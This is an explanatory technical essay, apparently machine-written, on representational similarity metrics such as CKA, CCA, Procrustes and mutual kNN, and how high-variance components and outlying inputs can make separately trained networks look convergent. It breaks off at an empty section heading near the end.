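# How representational similarity metrics can produce apparent convergence between neural networks

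## What the similarity metrics compute and why convergence claims rest on them

A representational similarity metric is a formula for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records how one layer of each responds, and computes a single number from the two recordings, usually between 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers use these numbers to find out whether networks that start from different random weights end up alike, which layers correspond in networks of different designs, and how closely a network trained only on images resembles one trained only on text. Neuroscientists compare brain areas, individuals and species in much the same way, and machine learning took one of its metrics from neuroscience.

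A convergence claim holds that separately trained networks have similar representations, or that their representations become more similar as the networks grow more capable. Much of the evidence for such claims consists of high or rising similarity scores. But the metrics differ a good deal in what they compute, and a score can be high for reasons that have little to do with what the networks learned.

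### Representations, and why units do not match up

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Recording the activations of a layer's d units on n inputs gives a table with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit. This table is the layer's representation.

Comparing two networks by matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on fails even when the networks have the same design, because nothing in training fixes the order of the units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

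Rotation is a subtler obstacle. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Two networks can arrange the points identically but rotate the arrangement differently relative to the axes, so that a distinction carried by a single unit in one network is spread over many units in the other. Training is often no more likely to produce one orientation than the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) points out that when the initial random weights favor no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. Units also cannot be paired one to one if one layer has 512 and the other 768.

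Researchers usually avoid these problems by comparing relations among inputs instead of individual units. Even if the axes of two networks don't match, researchers can still compare which inputs lie close together in each network, or look for patterns of variation across the inputs that occur in both.

### The metrics

In the formulas below, X (n rows, d columns) and Y (n rows, d′ columns) are the two networks' representations of the same n inputs, in the same order. Each column is centered by subtracting that unit's average over the inputs. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

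Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the comparison of networks, starts from the Gram matrix. This is the n-by-n table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs: multiply the activations for input i by those for input j, unit by unit, and add up. A large positive entry means that the two inputs produce similar activity. With K = XXᵀ for one network and L = YYᵀ for the other,

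CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The middle expression treats each Gram matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The right-hand expression computes the same value from the units by summing the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. A score of 1 means that the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the networks place the inputs in the same arrangement up to rotation and overall size. This measure is linear CKA, and CKA without further qualification means this version. Other versions replace the inner product with another measure of closeness, called a kernel. The most common is the RBF kernel, which falls off with distance at a rate the researcher sets.

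Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on directions. A direction here is a weighted sum of units. The procedure finds the weights w₁ for X and v₁ for Y that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it runs out of directions in the narrower layer. The score is the average of the correlations:

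ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), CCA(X, Y) = (1/d) Σ ρᵢ, with d the smaller of the two widths

Some papers average the squares instead. A score of 1 means that some linear map of the wider representation reproduces the narrower one exactly.

Plain CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same vote as a dominant one. Two variants try to correct this. SVCCA first reduces each representation to its leading principal components, the directions of greatest variation, keeping enough of them to account for a set share of the variance (usually 99 percent), and then applies CCA to what remains:

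SVCCA(X, Y) = CCA(X̃, Ỹ), where X̃ and Ỹ are the reduced representations

A score of 1 means a perfect linear match between the retained parts. PWCCA keeps every direction but weights its correlation by how much that direction contributes to the units of X:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨Xwᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and xⱼ the j-th column of X

Here a score of 1 means that every direction with any weight in X has a perfectly correlated direction in Y. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is also a weighted form of CCA, with each direction weighted by the variance it carries in both networks.

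Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the import from neuroscience. For each network the researcher fills a table D with the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, strings the n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries into a list, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(list of D_X, list of D_Y)

The original version computes dissimilarity from the correlation between two inputs' activity patterns, and its final step is a rank correlation, so a score of 1 means both networks rank all pairs of inputs in the same order, from most to least alike.

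Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two representations after rotating or reflecting one to bring it as close as possible to the other.

P(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, so that P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that the second expression also works for layers of unequal width. The expression is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. If the representations are both scaled to size 1 first, a distance of 1 means that the overlap term (the sum of singular values) is half its maximum.

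The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score, or mutual kNN, discards most of the geometry. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbors among the other inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count the overlap:

mutual kNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k nearest neighbors in both networks. The score does not depend on the order of those neighbors, their distances, or how the inputs farther away are arranged.

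### A case small enough to compute by hand

Take four inputs and two networks with two units each.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| truck | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In both networks unit 1 separates animals from vehicles and unit 2 separates small things from large ones. Network B just responds twice as strongly to the difference between animals and vehicles. All columns already average zero. The inner product of cat and dog in network A is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and in network B it is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3. Filling in the rest gives the two Gram matrices:

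| | A: cat | A: dog | A: car | A: truck | B: cat | B: dog | B: car | B: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| dog | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| car | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| truck | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

We then multiply matching entries and sum the products. The cat row gives 2·5 + 0·3 + 0·(−3) + (−2)·(−5) = 20, and every other row also gives 20, for a total of 80. The squared entries of A's matrix add up to 32 and those of B's to 272, so CKA = 80 / √(32 · 272) = 80 / 93.3 ≈ 0.86.

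Suppose a third network, C, holds the same points as A but rotated by 45 degrees. Cat is now at (1.41, 0), dog at (0, −1.41), car at (0, 1.41) and truck at (−1.41, 0). No unit of C matches a unit of A, and each unit of C correlates with both of A's units at 0.71 in absolute value. But the inner products are the same as in A (cat with truck, for instance, is still −2), so the Gram matrices are identical and CKA between A and C is 1.

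The other metrics give different values for A and B, all of them correct. CCA returns 1, because doubling a unit does not change its correlations. Mutual kNN with k = 2 also returns 1, because each input has the same two nearest neighbors in both networks. For example, cat's are dog and car. RSA with ordinary distances and a rank correlation gives 0.87, because cat is equally far from dog and car in A but closer to dog in B. The Procrustes distance is 2, or 0.32 after both representations are scaled to the same size.

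### What counts as the same

A metric ignores a change to a representation if the change never alters that representation's score against any other. Otherwise, the metric registers the change. The table combines the invariances listed by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues with the scores from the example.

| Metric | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | A against B |
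|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | registers | 0.86 |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | 1 |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | registers, if the retained directions change | 1 |
| PWCCA | registers | ignores | registers | 1 |
| RSA, correlation between activity patterns | registers | ignores | registers | not meaningful with two units |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | ignores | ignores | registers | 0.87 |
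| Procrustes distance | ignores | registers, unless one equalizes sizes first | registers | 0.32 after equalizing (0 is a match) |
| Mutual kNN | ignores | ignores | registers, if neighbors change | 1 |

The entries for PWCCA and the original form of RSA may look odd, since both metrics are sensitive to rotation. PWCCA is sensitive because its weights sum contributions to individual units, and a rotation changes what those units are. Similarly, RSA is sensitive because correlating two activity patterns involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes.

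Choosing a metric therefore means deciding which differences between networks count. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this choice as specifying a group of transformations that leave a representation equivalent, then using a metric that is invariant to exactly that group. Mathematics does not determine which group is right. There is a good argument for ignoring every invertible linear map. The next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, so replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged. Any difference that the next layer could undo in this way seems not to matter to the computation.

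Kornblith and colleagues reject that argument, and I think their reasons are mostly good. In practice, a metric with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Training is also sensitive to scale even where the final function is not, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. They also observe that separately trained networks develop similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions appears to carry information that CCA ignores. Even rotation can lose information. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright, which the axes of a rotated copy no longer have.

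A test by Kornblith and colleagues probably persuaded many researchers to use CKA. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs. For each layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for mean CCA, 9.9 percent for SVCCA and 11.1 percent for PWCCA. (On transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the metrics did reasonably well.) However, the test only measures how well a metric ranks layers. A metric can rank the right layer first every time and still give scores that are all too high, and convergence claims depend on the size of the scores and on how they change from one pair of networks to the next.

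### Two hypotheses about convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the best-known convergence claim. It hypothesizes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) differ. On this view, pictures and captions are projections of the same world, so a network that models either well enough ends up modeling that world. The paper proposes three pressures toward convergence: few representations serve many tasks at once, large networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favors simple solutions.

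The paper also gives a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealized world of discrete events that each modality records without loss. If a network is trained to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time, then under mild conditions the inner product between its representations of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Lossless recording preserves those frequencies, so networks trained on images and on text arrive at the same table of inner products. This table is a Gram matrix, which is also what CKA compares, so the hypothesis is closely tied to the metrics. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for lossless recordings, and captions are not lossless.

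Outside the idealized world, the hypothesis is less definite. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates it as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", and notes that this can be formalized in more than one way. Networks A and B above have already converged if the transform can be any invertible linear map, but not if it can only be a rotation with uniform scaling. In practice, the choice of metric often determines which transforms are allowed.

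The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment research and concerns concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (John Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a gear's rotation angle is all one needs to know about its atoms to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same ones. If the hypothesis is true, Wentworth argues, alignment becomes much simpler, because human values concern things like trees and other people, and an AI system would have concepts of them close to our own.

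The two hypotheses differ slightly, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups both among arguments for universality, the view that neural systems develop common concepts at sufficient scale. The paper draws a consequence for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks: the worry that machines think in concepts foreign to us should shrink as models grow. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, called the evidence for universality mixed. They cite similar features and circuits across image networks, but also a study in which small networks learning group composition, a kind of abstract arithmetic, acquired different representations in different orders even with the same architecture and data order.

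### From a high score to the same concepts

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) explicitly treat similarity scores as evidence of shared concepts. They cite Huh and colleagues' results, along with successful attempts to graft and merge networks, as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They add observations about human language and human-interpretable structure inside networks, and conclude that there is ample evidence for a high degree of convergence in "internal concepts".

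This step needs care because two agents can agree on every prediction about what they observe and still explain it with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two conditions must hold to guarantee that one agent's hidden variable is a function of the other's, however the other explains the same observations. The parts of the observed world must be independent of one another given that variable, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be determined from any chunk of the gas and the chunks share nothing else. The similarity metrics measure how activations vary over a sample of inputs, and none of them tests for either condition.

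*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from philosophy. It argues that methods based on covariation, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs whenever a photograph shows a cow, and nearly all the cows in the photographs stand on grass, the pattern could stand for cows, for grass, or for either. Two networks could score as very similar on such photographs even if one responds to cows and the other to grass. Telling them apart would require photographs of cows without grass, such as cows on beaches, rather than more photographs of the same kind.

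At least three different claims can hide behind the statement that two networks have similar representations.

The weakest claim is that a score exceeds chance. Testing it requires knowing the chance level, which is seldom zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that mutual kNN averages k/(n − 1) for two unrelated representations. In the example with cats and trucks, that is 2/3, so the perfect score there was weaker evidence of similarity than it appeared. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 10 neighbors and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, which gives a chance level of about 0.01 for a single comparison. Their highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times that level but far from 1. Because they report the best of many layer pairs, the score expected by chance is higher than 0.01. They leave open whether the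 gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

A second claim is that the score rises with capability, which is what "converging" properly means. Huh and colleagues report that the better a language model predicts text, the more its neighborhoods agree with those of vision models. An above-chance score need not rise with capability, and a score can rise without any growth in real similarity if larger models happen to have a higher chance level. The choice of metric also matters. Huh and colleagues say that they found only a very weak trend when they first tried CKA, and that they preferred mutual kNN partly because CKA's definition of alignment seemed too strict for their purpose. They suggest that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to one about neighbors.

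The strongest claim, and the one the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, is that two networks use the same information. A similarity score is only indirect evidence for this. A layer can contain a distinction that later layers never use, and two networks can share their most prominent patterns of activity while smaller patterns determine their outputs. Klabunde and colleagues observe that it is safer to infer in the other direction, from behavior to representations, because if two networks behave differently, some layer must differ too, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. To show that networks use the same information, a researcher has to compare their behavior or intervene on them, for instance by model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the combination performs.

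## How a few high-variance directions decide the score

Linear CKA weights each direction by the product of its variances in the two networks, so directions with high variance in both count disproportionately. Two representations can score 0.99 while agreeing on only one direction out of 101, if that direction has much more variance than the others.

### CKA in principal components

A centered representation X breaks up into principal components. Each component i has a list uᵢ, scaled to length 1, that gives every input's position along that direction, and a number λᵢ for how widely the inputs spread along it. (Strictly, λᵢ is the variance times the number of inputs, but the number of inputs cancels below, so λᵢ can stand for the variance.) The Gram matrix is then a sum with one term per component:

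K = Σ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

CKA multiplies the matching entries of two Gram matrices and adds up the products. For a single pair of terms, uᵢuᵢᵀ from X and u′ⱼu′ⱼᵀ from Y, that sum is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists. Adding up all the pairs and dividing by the sizes of the two Gram matrices gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derive:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σ λᵢ² · √Σ λ′ⱼ²)

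The example with cat, dog, car and truck gives the same score this way. The two units in each network are its two components, with sizes 4 and 4 in A and 16 and 4 in B. The score is (4·16 + 4·4) / (√32 · √272) = 80 / 93.3, or 0.86.

Suppose both networks contain the same component with the same variance λ. It adds λ² to the numerator, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. Mean squared CCA uses the same squared cosines but leaves the variances out:

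mean squared CCA(X, Y) = (1/d) Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩²

Procrustes lies between the two. Dividing its overlap term by the sizes of the two representations gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

S(X, Y) = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

If both representations have size 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2S, where S is their overlap. A component with variance λ that both networks share adds λ to S, not λ².

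Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what each metric loses when noise of equal variance replaces a single component k and everything else stays the same:

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ², S ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σ λᵢ

The measured scores closely followed the predictions of both formulas on five sets of brain recordings from nonhuman primates. Replacing a component that holds 1 percent of the variance lowers S by one hundredth. The drop in CKA depends on how uneven the other variances are, and it is often far too small to notice.

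### One shared direction out of 101

Suppose two representations share one component of variance 10. Each also has 100 components of variance 0.1 that are unrelated to the other network's components, and there are enough inputs that the cosines between unrelated components are essentially zero. Each representation has a total variance of 10 + 100 · 0.1 = 20, so the two share half their variance but only one of their 101 directions.

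The numerator of CKA is 10 · 10 = 100. Each sum in the denominator is 10² + 100 · 0.1² = 101, so CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. The normalized Procrustes similarity is 10/20 = 0.5, and the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/101, or 0.01. The table also shows how the scores change as the shared component shrinks and the other hundred stay the same.

| Variance of the shared component | Share of total variance | CKA | Normalized Procrustes similarity | Mean squared CCA |
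|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the networks share a fifth of their variance, CKA is still 0.86. Networks A and B in the earlier example have the same score but contain the same two distinctions, so a reader cannot distinguish these cases from CKA alone.

SVCCA hardly helps here, although it was meant to fix CCA's insensitivity to variance. To keep 99 percent of the variance in the first row, it has to keep the large component and 98 of the small ones, so the score is 1/99.

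If the two networks instead agree on all 100 small components and disagree on the large one, CKA drops to 0.01, mean squared CCA rises to 0.99, and the Procrustes similarity is again 0.5. The large component can therefore hide agreement as well as disagreement. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a related result for noise. If one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong random noise spread over many units, CKA between them falls to about √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and P is the number of data points. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 data points, this is about 0.1.

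Real representations can be at least as lopsided as the example. When Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted only the leading principal component of a representation, CKA between the remainder and the original fell to 0.27. For deletions the component formula reduces to

CKA(original, truncated copy) = √(Σ λᵢ² over the kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

so a score of 0.27 means that the leading component alone held about 93 percent of the summed squared variances. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, describe the limiting case: as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both representations, CKA becomes the squared cosine between the two first components, and nothing else in either layer affects it.

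### Deleting components from BERT

This would matter little if the small components were useless. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether they are. They took the last layer of BERT base, an early language model with 768 units per layer, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. As they deleted more components, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that shows what information can be read from a representation, to tell positive from negative movie reviews using what remained. They also used each metric to measure the distance between the truncated representation and the original.

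A metric counted as detecting the damage once its distance between the truncated copy and the original exceeded its average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

| Metric | Components deleted before the metric detected it | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

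The damaged layer had a higher CKA with the original than an intact layer from a network with another seed did, until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA stayed high because, as the deletion formula shows, removing small components barely changes a sum of squares. In the worked example, deleting all 100 small components would leave CKA at 0.995.

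The thresholds also depend on how far apart a metric places different seeds, since it takes more damage to exceed a larger distance. PWCCA's early detection is more impressive because it places different seeds very far apart.

PWCCA also puts networks trained from different seeds too far apart. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that differed only in its random seed, and averaged the results over five such pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, even the first or last. If that were accurate, changing the random seed would matter more than passing through most of the network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to the other network's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

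Ding and colleagues suggest that both failures come from how the metrics weight a representation's components. Random initialization adds noise, particularly to the unimportant components, while successive layers of the same network tend to preserve them. CCA-family metrics weight these components heavily and so exaggerate the difference between seeds, whereas CKA gives them almost no weight and so fails to detect their deletion.

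Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations between distance and loss of probe accuracy. For deletions, they used ten BERT models and 14 levels of deletion in each of five layers. PWCCA correlated with the accuracy loss at 0.87, Procrustes at 0.86 and CKA at 0.75. The gap was wider in the last layer, where the correlations were 0.96, 0.93 and 0.77. When the representations differed in depth and seed, the order reversed, with CKA at 0.91, Procrustes at 0.89 and PWCCA at 0.83. CKA measures differences well when they show up in the high-variance directions, as differences in depth apparently do. Procrustes came close to the best metric in both tests, roughly as expected of a metric that counts variance once.

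These results come from one small model and a few probing tasks, and some of the variation between seeds first treated as noise turned out to correlate with real differences in behavior. The deletion result is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the formula whenever the variances are uneven and the small components contain useful information.

### Optimizing noise toward a high score

Deleting components from a representation shows what a metric misses. Cloos and colleagues instead asked what a representation must contain to score high. They started with random numbers in the same shape as a reference dataset and adjusted them by gradient ascent until the similarity score was near 1. As the score rose, they measured how well a linear regression on the synthetic data predicted each principal component of the reference, and how well a classifier decoded the experimental variables from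 the synthetic data.

The first reference dataset had only two components. When their variances were about equal, synthetic data optimized for either CKA or Procrustes captured both components together. As the second component's variance was reduced, optimizing for Procrustes still captured it early, but optimizing for CKA didn't capture it until the score was close to its maximum. With real brain recordings, the synthetic data also captured components from largest to smallest, and the small ones appeared at a much higher score under CKA than under Procrustes.

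In one of the datasets, monkeys watched colored moving dots and, depending on a cue, reported either the color or the direction of motion. The researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, a brain area involved in directing gaze. Even when CKA between the synthetic data and the recordings was near 1, a classifier decoded the cue less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. The synthetic data therefore lacked some of the information the monkeys needed for the task.

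Cloos and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances, and the score at which each component appeared barely changed. The order in which components appear therefore depends mainly on their variances rather than on what they represent.

The researchers found no single threshold for a good score. They looked for the score at which synthetic data carried 90 percent of the readable task information. Within a single dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the metric. It also varied between datasets, so a rescaled Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8.

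Finally, they optimized two metrics at once to see which combinations of scores are possible. On the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Reporting Procrustes next to CKA is therefore an easy way to check whether the agreement extends beyond the top few components. It does if both scores are high, but it may not if only CKA is high.

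These results may partly reflect the optimizer, which follows the steepest path to a high score, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. Trained networks also don't arrive at their representations by maximizing CKA with one another. But the formula for replacing a single component predicts the same emphasis on high-variance directions without involving an optimizer, and the synthetic data prove that CKA can be high even when task information is missing. They don't show how often this happens between trained networks.

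### Are the small components noise?

Defenders of CKA can reasonably reply that low-variance directions may be mostly noise, either leftovers from random initialization or quirks of individual inputs that the network never uses. If so, a metric should ignore them, and CCA's low score in the worked example would be the misleading one.

Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, and that these distances are useful in practice, for example in style transfer, where a program redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. They also looked at which directions two image classifiers shared. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, roughly one for each of the 10 classes the networks had to tell apart. The large components there probably contain most of the information needed to predict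 the training labels.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found something similar with a different metric. It reduced an image model and several language models to their leading components before computing mutual kNN on captioned images from Wikipedia. Keeping only the components that accounted for 40 percent of the variance left agreement unchanged or slightly higher for most models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. Agreement collapsed when the representations were compressed much further, so a handful of components was not enough.

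The paper suggests that the discarded directions mainly hold noise or information specific to one modality. This distinction is crucial for a convergence claim because noise is irrelevant to whether two networks have learned the same thing, while modality-specific information is a real difference between them. If a vision model stores the exact pose of a car in directions that the language model lacks, removing those directions raises the score by hiding that difference.

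Variance is also a poor guide to importance because it depends on how many units repeat a feature. Ten copies of a unit with variance 1 form a single component of variance 10. In the worked example, the shared component could be one feature repeated by ten units. If only one unit carried that feature, CKA would be 0.50 instead of 0.99, although each network would contain the same information as before.

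Repetition can also lower the score. Suppose two networks have the same two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, but one network has ten copies of the first feature and the other has ten copies of the second. CKA between them is (10 · 1 + 1 · 10) / 101, or 0.20, and with a hundred copies it is 0.02. The next layer can compensate by dividing its weights by the number of copies, so the networks can compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function and contain the same essential features.

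### Letting a probe decide

The most direct way to start testing whether small components are noise is with probes. The researcher trains one probe on the full representation and another on the large components alone, then compares their accuracy on held-out inputs. If the accuracy is the same, the small components were noise for that task, and a high CKA covers the information that matters for it. If the probe trained on the large components is less accurate, the small components carried task-relevant information that CKA barely counted.

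In BERT's last layer, removing 55 percent of the components lowered accuracy from 80 to 75 percent, so at least some of the smaller components were informative about sentiment. In one case among the brain recordings, however, a classifier read the color-or-motion cue slightly better after Cloos and colleagues removed the smallest components from prefrontal cortex data. The reply that the small components are noise therefore holds for only some representations, and researchers cannot tell which from CKA alone.

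Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that the metrics are closely related to probes. Their comparison assigns a random target value to every input, fits the best linear readout of that target from each network, and measures how well the two readouts agree. The average agreement over many random targets, once normalized, equals CKA if the fit penalizes large weights and mean squared CCA if it penalizes large outputs.

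CKA emphasizes high-variance components because of how it penalizes the readout's weights. A readout needs large weights to recover a low-variance component at full strength, so under CKA's penalty each component is multiplied by its λ, while under CCA's penalty all components keep their full strength. CKA therefore compares what a readout with small weights can get from each network. It is unclear whether a network's next layer resembles such a readout, since training can give it large weights where they help.

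A real probe replaces the random targets with one that somebody cares about, such as sentiment. Harvey and colleagues mention a possible way to compare networks with such probes, which is to fit a readout for the same target in each network and check whether the two readouts agree input by input. This test is narrower than CKA, but a high result clearly means that the two networks' readouts for that target give similar outputs on the inputs tested.

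But probes have their own version of the weighting problem. An ordinary least-squares probe weights each principal component by its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a component with tiny variance can get a very large weight from a slight correlation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyzes such unregularized probes, including on the language model Llama-2-7B, and explains why they tend to find directions that are unfaithful under intervention. Such a direction predicts a quantity, but changing the activations along it does not change the network's behavior accordingly. Penalizing large weights limits the influence of low-variance components, but if the penalty is too strong, the probe will miss information that is present. Choosing the strength of the penalty is much like choosing between CCA and CKA.

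The probe still has an advantage over a similarity score because its accuracy on new inputs can show that the penalty was set badly. But a probe, too, shows only what information a layer contains, and later layers may never use that information.

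## How a few outlying inputs raise or lower the score

A component can have high variance because all the inputs spread out along it, or because a few inputs lie very far from the rest. In the second case, the component separates the outliers from the other inputs and shows little else. Because CKA squares variances, those few inputs can determine the whole score. They lower it if they are outliers in only one of the two networks, even when the representations otherwise match, and raise it if they are outliers in both, even when the representations have nothing else in common.

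### Moving some of the inputs in one copy

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score can fall. They copied a centered representation X of n inputs and, in the copy, moved only a share p of the inputs by a distance c, all in the same direction. They then compared the copy with the original as c grew.

Let z be a list with one entry per input, 1 if the input moved and 0 if it stayed, minus the list's average. The move adds c²zzᵀ to the copy's Gram matrix, plus terms that grow only in proportion to c. For large c the copy's Gram matrix is therefore almost exactly c²zzᵀ, which contains no information except which inputs moved. CKA ignores overall size, so with K as the original's Gram matrix,

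CKA → zᵀKz / (‖z‖² · ‖K‖)

The numerator is the squared length of the sum of the moved inputs' original positions, or (pn)²‖μ‖² if μ is their average position. ‖z‖² equals np(1 − p). ‖K‖ equals n times the average squared length of an input, divided by √D. Here D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the effective dimension, which is 1 if a single component has all the variance and d if d components share it equally. Substituting gives the theorem:

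limit of CKA = p/(1 − p) · ‖μ‖² / (average ‖x‖²) · √D

The formula no longer depends on the direction of the move. It also gives the same value whether p and μ describe the inputs that moved or the ones that stayed.

In the example with cat, dog, car and truck, network B is network A with the two animals moved a distance of 2 away from the vehicles, which lowered CKA to 0.86. If the animals keep moving, the score levels off at 0.71, since p = 1/2, ‖μ‖² = 1, the average squared length is 2 and D = 2. The drop is mild because half of the inputs moved and they already formed a cluster. When only a single input of typical length moves, the formula reduces to about √D/n. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, moving one input far enough can lower CKA from 1 to 0.0005.

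Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer image classifier. They recorded the activations in its last layer before the output for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fitted a linear classifier that labeled about 91 percent of them correctly. They then moved whole classes in directions that did not cross the classifier's boundaries, so it worked equally well on both versions. CKA quickly fell to about 0 as the distance grew. Moving a single image also made CKA collapse, but only at a much greater distance. This is because moving a fraction p of the images by a distance c adds variance of p(1 − p)c², so one image in 10,000 has to move about 30 times as far as a tenth of the images to add the same amount.

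They also built an artificial case from two clouds of 10,000 points, each filling a cube in 1,000 dimensions, and moved one cloud away from the other. Nothing changed inside either cloud, and the two remained separate throughout, yet CKA dropped below 0.2. (The formula gives a limit of 0.11.)

Davari and colleagues made these moves by hand and acknowledge that some may not occur in many applications. This kind of error is also fairly harmless for a convergence claim, because it makes similar networks look different.

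### The same outlier in both networks

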